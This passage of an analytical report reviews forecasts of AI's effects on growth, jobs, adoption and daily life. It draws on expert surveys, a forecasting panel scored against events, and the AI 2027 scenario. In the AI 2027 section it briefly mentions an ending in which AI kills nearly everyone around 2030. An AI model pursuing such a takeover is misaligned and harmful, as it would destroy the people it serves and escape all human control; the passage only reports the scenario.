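The most thorough forecast of AI's economic effects is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Respondents had time to think, spending about eight hours on the survey on average. But few of the 4,866 experts invited took part, and only two of the economists came from the researchers' list of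 Nobel laureates and other famous names.

Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all five-day programming jobs, robots wash dishes as fast as people do, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
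- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can finish years of research in months or days.

AI had to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do. The descriptions left open how widely anyone would use it.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
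| Chance of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 59.3% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
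| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and an ageing population would lower it even without AI.

The economists think AI will probably improve a great deal by 2030, but they expect economic growth to stay close to its recent rate. Their most common explanation is that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cite trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of power and chips.

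The forecast for rapid progress includes about 10 million jobs lost to AI by 2050. Karger and colleagues get this number by comparing labor force participation of 55.0% with the 59.2% that economists expect if progress is slow. Applied to 270 million adults, the 4.2-point gap is about 11 million people, which they round down. That would be about 7% of the workforce over 25 years, whereas the jobs test requires a loss of 10% within five years.

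The economists also expect only a 5% difference in median household income in 2030, forecasting $87,000 after inflation if progress is rapid and $83,046 if it is slow. But none of these figures measures how many people change occupation. A clerk who becomes a care worker on similar pay meets the condition in the jobs test without affecting participation, unemployment or household income.

Economists also expect factory and trade jobs to decline most. If progress is rapid, they expect skilled trade and industrial work to fall from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while white-collar work stays at about a fifth. Nothing in 2026 supports that pattern yet, since AI has advanced much faster in office work than in factory work.

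Compounded to 2030, the growth rates in the economists' main forecast imply an economy about 2.5% larger than it would be with slow AI progress, and those in their forecast for rapid progress imply one about 6.5% larger. Of the three paths in the previous section, the modest one adds 1.6% to GDP and the substantial one adds 8.3%, close to the 8.6% implied by the survey of American adults. The economists' main forecast is therefore much nearer the modest path, and even with rapid progress they expect a little less than the substantial one.

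### Disagreement about the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues conclude instead that the disagreement is mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. It is large within each of the four groups in their study, though the groups differ little from one another.

Their method uses the law of total variance to split the variance of a set of forecasts into the average variance within subgroups and the variance between the subgroups' averages. They apply it first to AI scenarios and then to individual economists. For growth up to 2030, about 84% of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth given the same AI progress, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

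This exaggerates the contrast because the calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios. If two economists disagree about which of those is more likely, the calculation counts that as a disagreement about the economy.

A rougher check keeps all three scenarios separate. It first compares two hypothetical economists whose odds are the upper and lower quartiles of the economists' answers. The one who is optimistic about AI's capabilities sees a 20% chance of rapid progress and a 17% chance of slow progress, while the sceptic sees 7% and 60%. If both use the median growth forecast for each scenario, they expect growth of 2.6% and 2.3%. If two economists instead share the average odds, but one uses the upper-quartile growth forecast in every scenario and the other uses the lower, they expect 2.9% and 2.0%. Disagreement about the economy therefore changes the forecast about two and a half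 times as much as disagreement about AI, which still supports the study's conclusion.

News of a more capable model should therefore change most economists' forecasts only slightly, while evidence about how firms respond to such models should change them more.

### How far 2026 has overtaken the scenarios

The last answers came in February 2026. By November the best models could complete, roughly half the time, programming tasks that take a person about a week. That is well past the slow scenario, but short of the "almost all" in the moderate one. In mathematics, AI has done work that belongs in the rapid scenario. Robotaxis are behind even the moderate scenario, since Waymo served only six American metropolitan areas in early 2026.

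No single scenario fits this mixture, but participants partly anticipated it. Those who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

The conditional forecasts have held up better than the odds given for rapid progress. Anyone who now thinks rapid progress is likely can read the rows for that scenario, which still show growth below 4% up to 2030. Karger and colleagues also compared their results with a separate survey from February 2026, whose respondents gave rapid progress higher odds but made much the same economic forecasts.

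All these forecasts may be too cautious, because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question. The researchers accept that this may have moved answers closer to those past figures.

### Scoring the expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds of the institute's panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. The panel's questions deal more with everyday use than those in the economists' study, and some of its forecasts can already be compared with events.

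| Question | Median expert, 2025 or 2026 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem? | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 |
| Longest software task done 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May, perhaps 6 to 9 by late 2026 |
| Share of US working hours assisted by AI | 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027, 18% in 2030 | 6.3% in spring 2026 |
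| Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips | 20% in 2030 | Roughly 0.7% in early 2026 |

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Forecasts of a proof can be graded with the Brier score, a standard measure that squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens. If the proof arrives, a 10% forecast scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, where 0 is perfect and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Some panellists gave low odds partly because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, which delays formal recognition of a proof.

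One bad score proves little, because a tenth of events given a 10% chance should happen. But the panel also guessed too low on software tasks. The 6 to 9 hours in the table come from Naam's comparison of METR's chart with real work. If those figures are right, AI has already roughly reached the eight-hour mark that the median expert expected by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament also underestimated AI's progress on several benchmarks, and superforecasters did so most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

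The panel has done much better on adoption. The prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027* contains the shorter-range forecasts, which imply that AI assists about 6% of working hours in 2026. Workers report 6.3%. The economists' forecast of 10.1% by the start of 2030 looks too low by comparison. The share has risen by about 1.5 percentage points a year since late 2024, and at that pace it would reach about 11.5% by then.

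The robotaxi forecast is also still plausible. Self-driving cars provided 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in late 2024, and that share would have to double about once a year to reach 20% by the end of 2030. Waymo's recent growth is close to that pace, with weekly rides rising from about 150,000 in late 2024 to more than 400,000 in early 2026. Superforecasters, however, expect the share to reach only 8%.

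So far, experts have underestimated what AI can do but have been about right on how much people use it. That record casts some doubt on the substantial path, on which AI would assist with about 17% of working hours by the start of 2028, twice the panel's forecast. On the modest path, the figure is about 10%. If the panel is right about hours again, the jobs test may never be met, and the services test probably won't be met until the late 2030s.

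The panel's employment forecast supports the same conclusion. The median expert expects 2% more white-collar jobs at the end of 2030 than at the start of 2025, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the loss would be about one white-collar job in 22.

### Forecasts about life at home

Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expects 15% of American adults to use AI daily for company or emotional support by 2030, up from 6% in 2025, and 30% by 2040. This would be a large change for those people, but it doesn't meet any of the three tests because an AI companion rarely replaces an appointment or a paid adviser.

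In June and July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast how much money American chatbot users would want, on average, to give up AI for a month. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast of about $450, or about $5,400 a year. In 2019 experiments, people wanted $3,648 to give up digital maps for a year and $17,530 to give up search engines. Respondents noted that a few heavy users who value AI very highly would dominate the average, so $450 is a poor guide to what a typical user would want. If AI progresses rapidly, the panel expects the average to reach $1,500 a month by 2030.

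Judging by the same survey, even large changes may not make people feel better off. With rapid progress, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, ten years more than with slow progress. Yet forecasters expect average life satisfaction worldwide, now 5.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, to rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. Many pointed out that the financial crisis and the pandemic had hardly changed it.

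### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose accurate predictions from 2021 came up earlier, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, AI upsets the job market for junior programmers in late 2026, automates programming in early 2027 and then speeds up AI research until superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. The story has two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone around 2030. In the other, people keep control, and by 2029 robots are common and many diseases have cures.

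The economic changes in the story come late and suddenly because they depend on AI first improving itself. Superintelligent AI then designs the robots and the factories that build them. A reader who doubts that step has no reason to accept the dates for household robots, even if the story's predictions about programming are accurate.

The date in AI 2027's title was never a firm prediction. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was a better central estimate, and some of his co-authors expected a longer wait. By the end of 2025 the group, now called the AI Futures Project, had moved its forecast for the full automation of programming to around 2030 or a little later. That revision is weak evidence that the original dates were far too early, because the group made it before most of the rapid gains METR measured in 2026.

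The AI Futures Project has also helped test shorter-term forecasts. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters surveyed about 2025 were roughly right on benchmarks, underestimated AI companies' revenue, and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI. Companies can evidently sell a lot of AI before most people think it matters.

### Krugman's fax machine and Keynes's short week

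In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's economic impact had been "no greater than the fax machine's". He expected the internet's growth to slow because he thought most people had nothing to say to each other, but he was wrong, and later admitted it. By 2005 about two thirds of American adults were online, and many used the internet every day to write to friends and read the news.

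His remark about the economy looked less foolish at the time than it does now, because online shopping was only about 2% of American retail sales in 2005. AI could likewise change how people get advice years before it has much effect on prices or employment.

John Maynard Keynes made the opposite mistake when he predicted in 1930 that within a hundred years people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and would need to work only about 15 hours a week. Income has risen by a factor within that range in both Britain and the United States, but full-time employees still work about 40 hours a week. People took most of the gains as more goods and services, so even a very large rise in productivity might not give the average adult an extra half hour of free time a day.

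### The forecasts on one timeline

The table puts the forecasts in order of the dates they give, with the substantial path for comparison.

| Date | Forecast | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2030 | Unemployment reaches 10 to 20% (Amodei, May 2025) | Job and pay: probably met |
| 2027 | AI automates programming and AI research (*AI 2027*) | Says nothing about ordinary life |
| 2029 | Robots are common, in one ending (*AI 2027*) | Goods: met |
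| 2030 | 15% of adults use AI for company every day (expert panel) | None |
| End of 2030 | White-collar jobs are up 2% on 2025 (expert panel) | Job and pay: probably not met |
| 2031 to 2033 | Substantial path | Services: met |
| 2032 to 2035 | Substantial path | Job and pay: met |
| 2040 | 60% chance that AI has helped solve a Millennium Prize Problem (expert panel) | Says nothing about ordinary life |
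| 2040 to 2045 | Substantial path | Goods, prices and free time: met |
| 2050 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 (expert panel) | Says nothing about ordinary life |
| 2050 | Participation falls to 55% if progress is rapid (economists) | Job and pay: probably not met |
| 2076 | Homes and vehicles look much as they do now (Lambert) | Goods: not met |

Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades" would also belong near the bottom, but they give no year.

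Amodei's forecast of high unemployment will be the easiest to check, because the five years he allowed for it end in May 2030. The economists expect unemployment of 5%, or 6% if progress is rapid. His forecast is so far from theirs that ordinary monthly statistics will show who was closer.

Nobody else in the table gives a date for the services test, although it depends less on employers or new machines than the other two tests do. The expert panel could forecast it directly, starting from the Census Bureau's 2025 figure for households that used AI instead of hiring someone.
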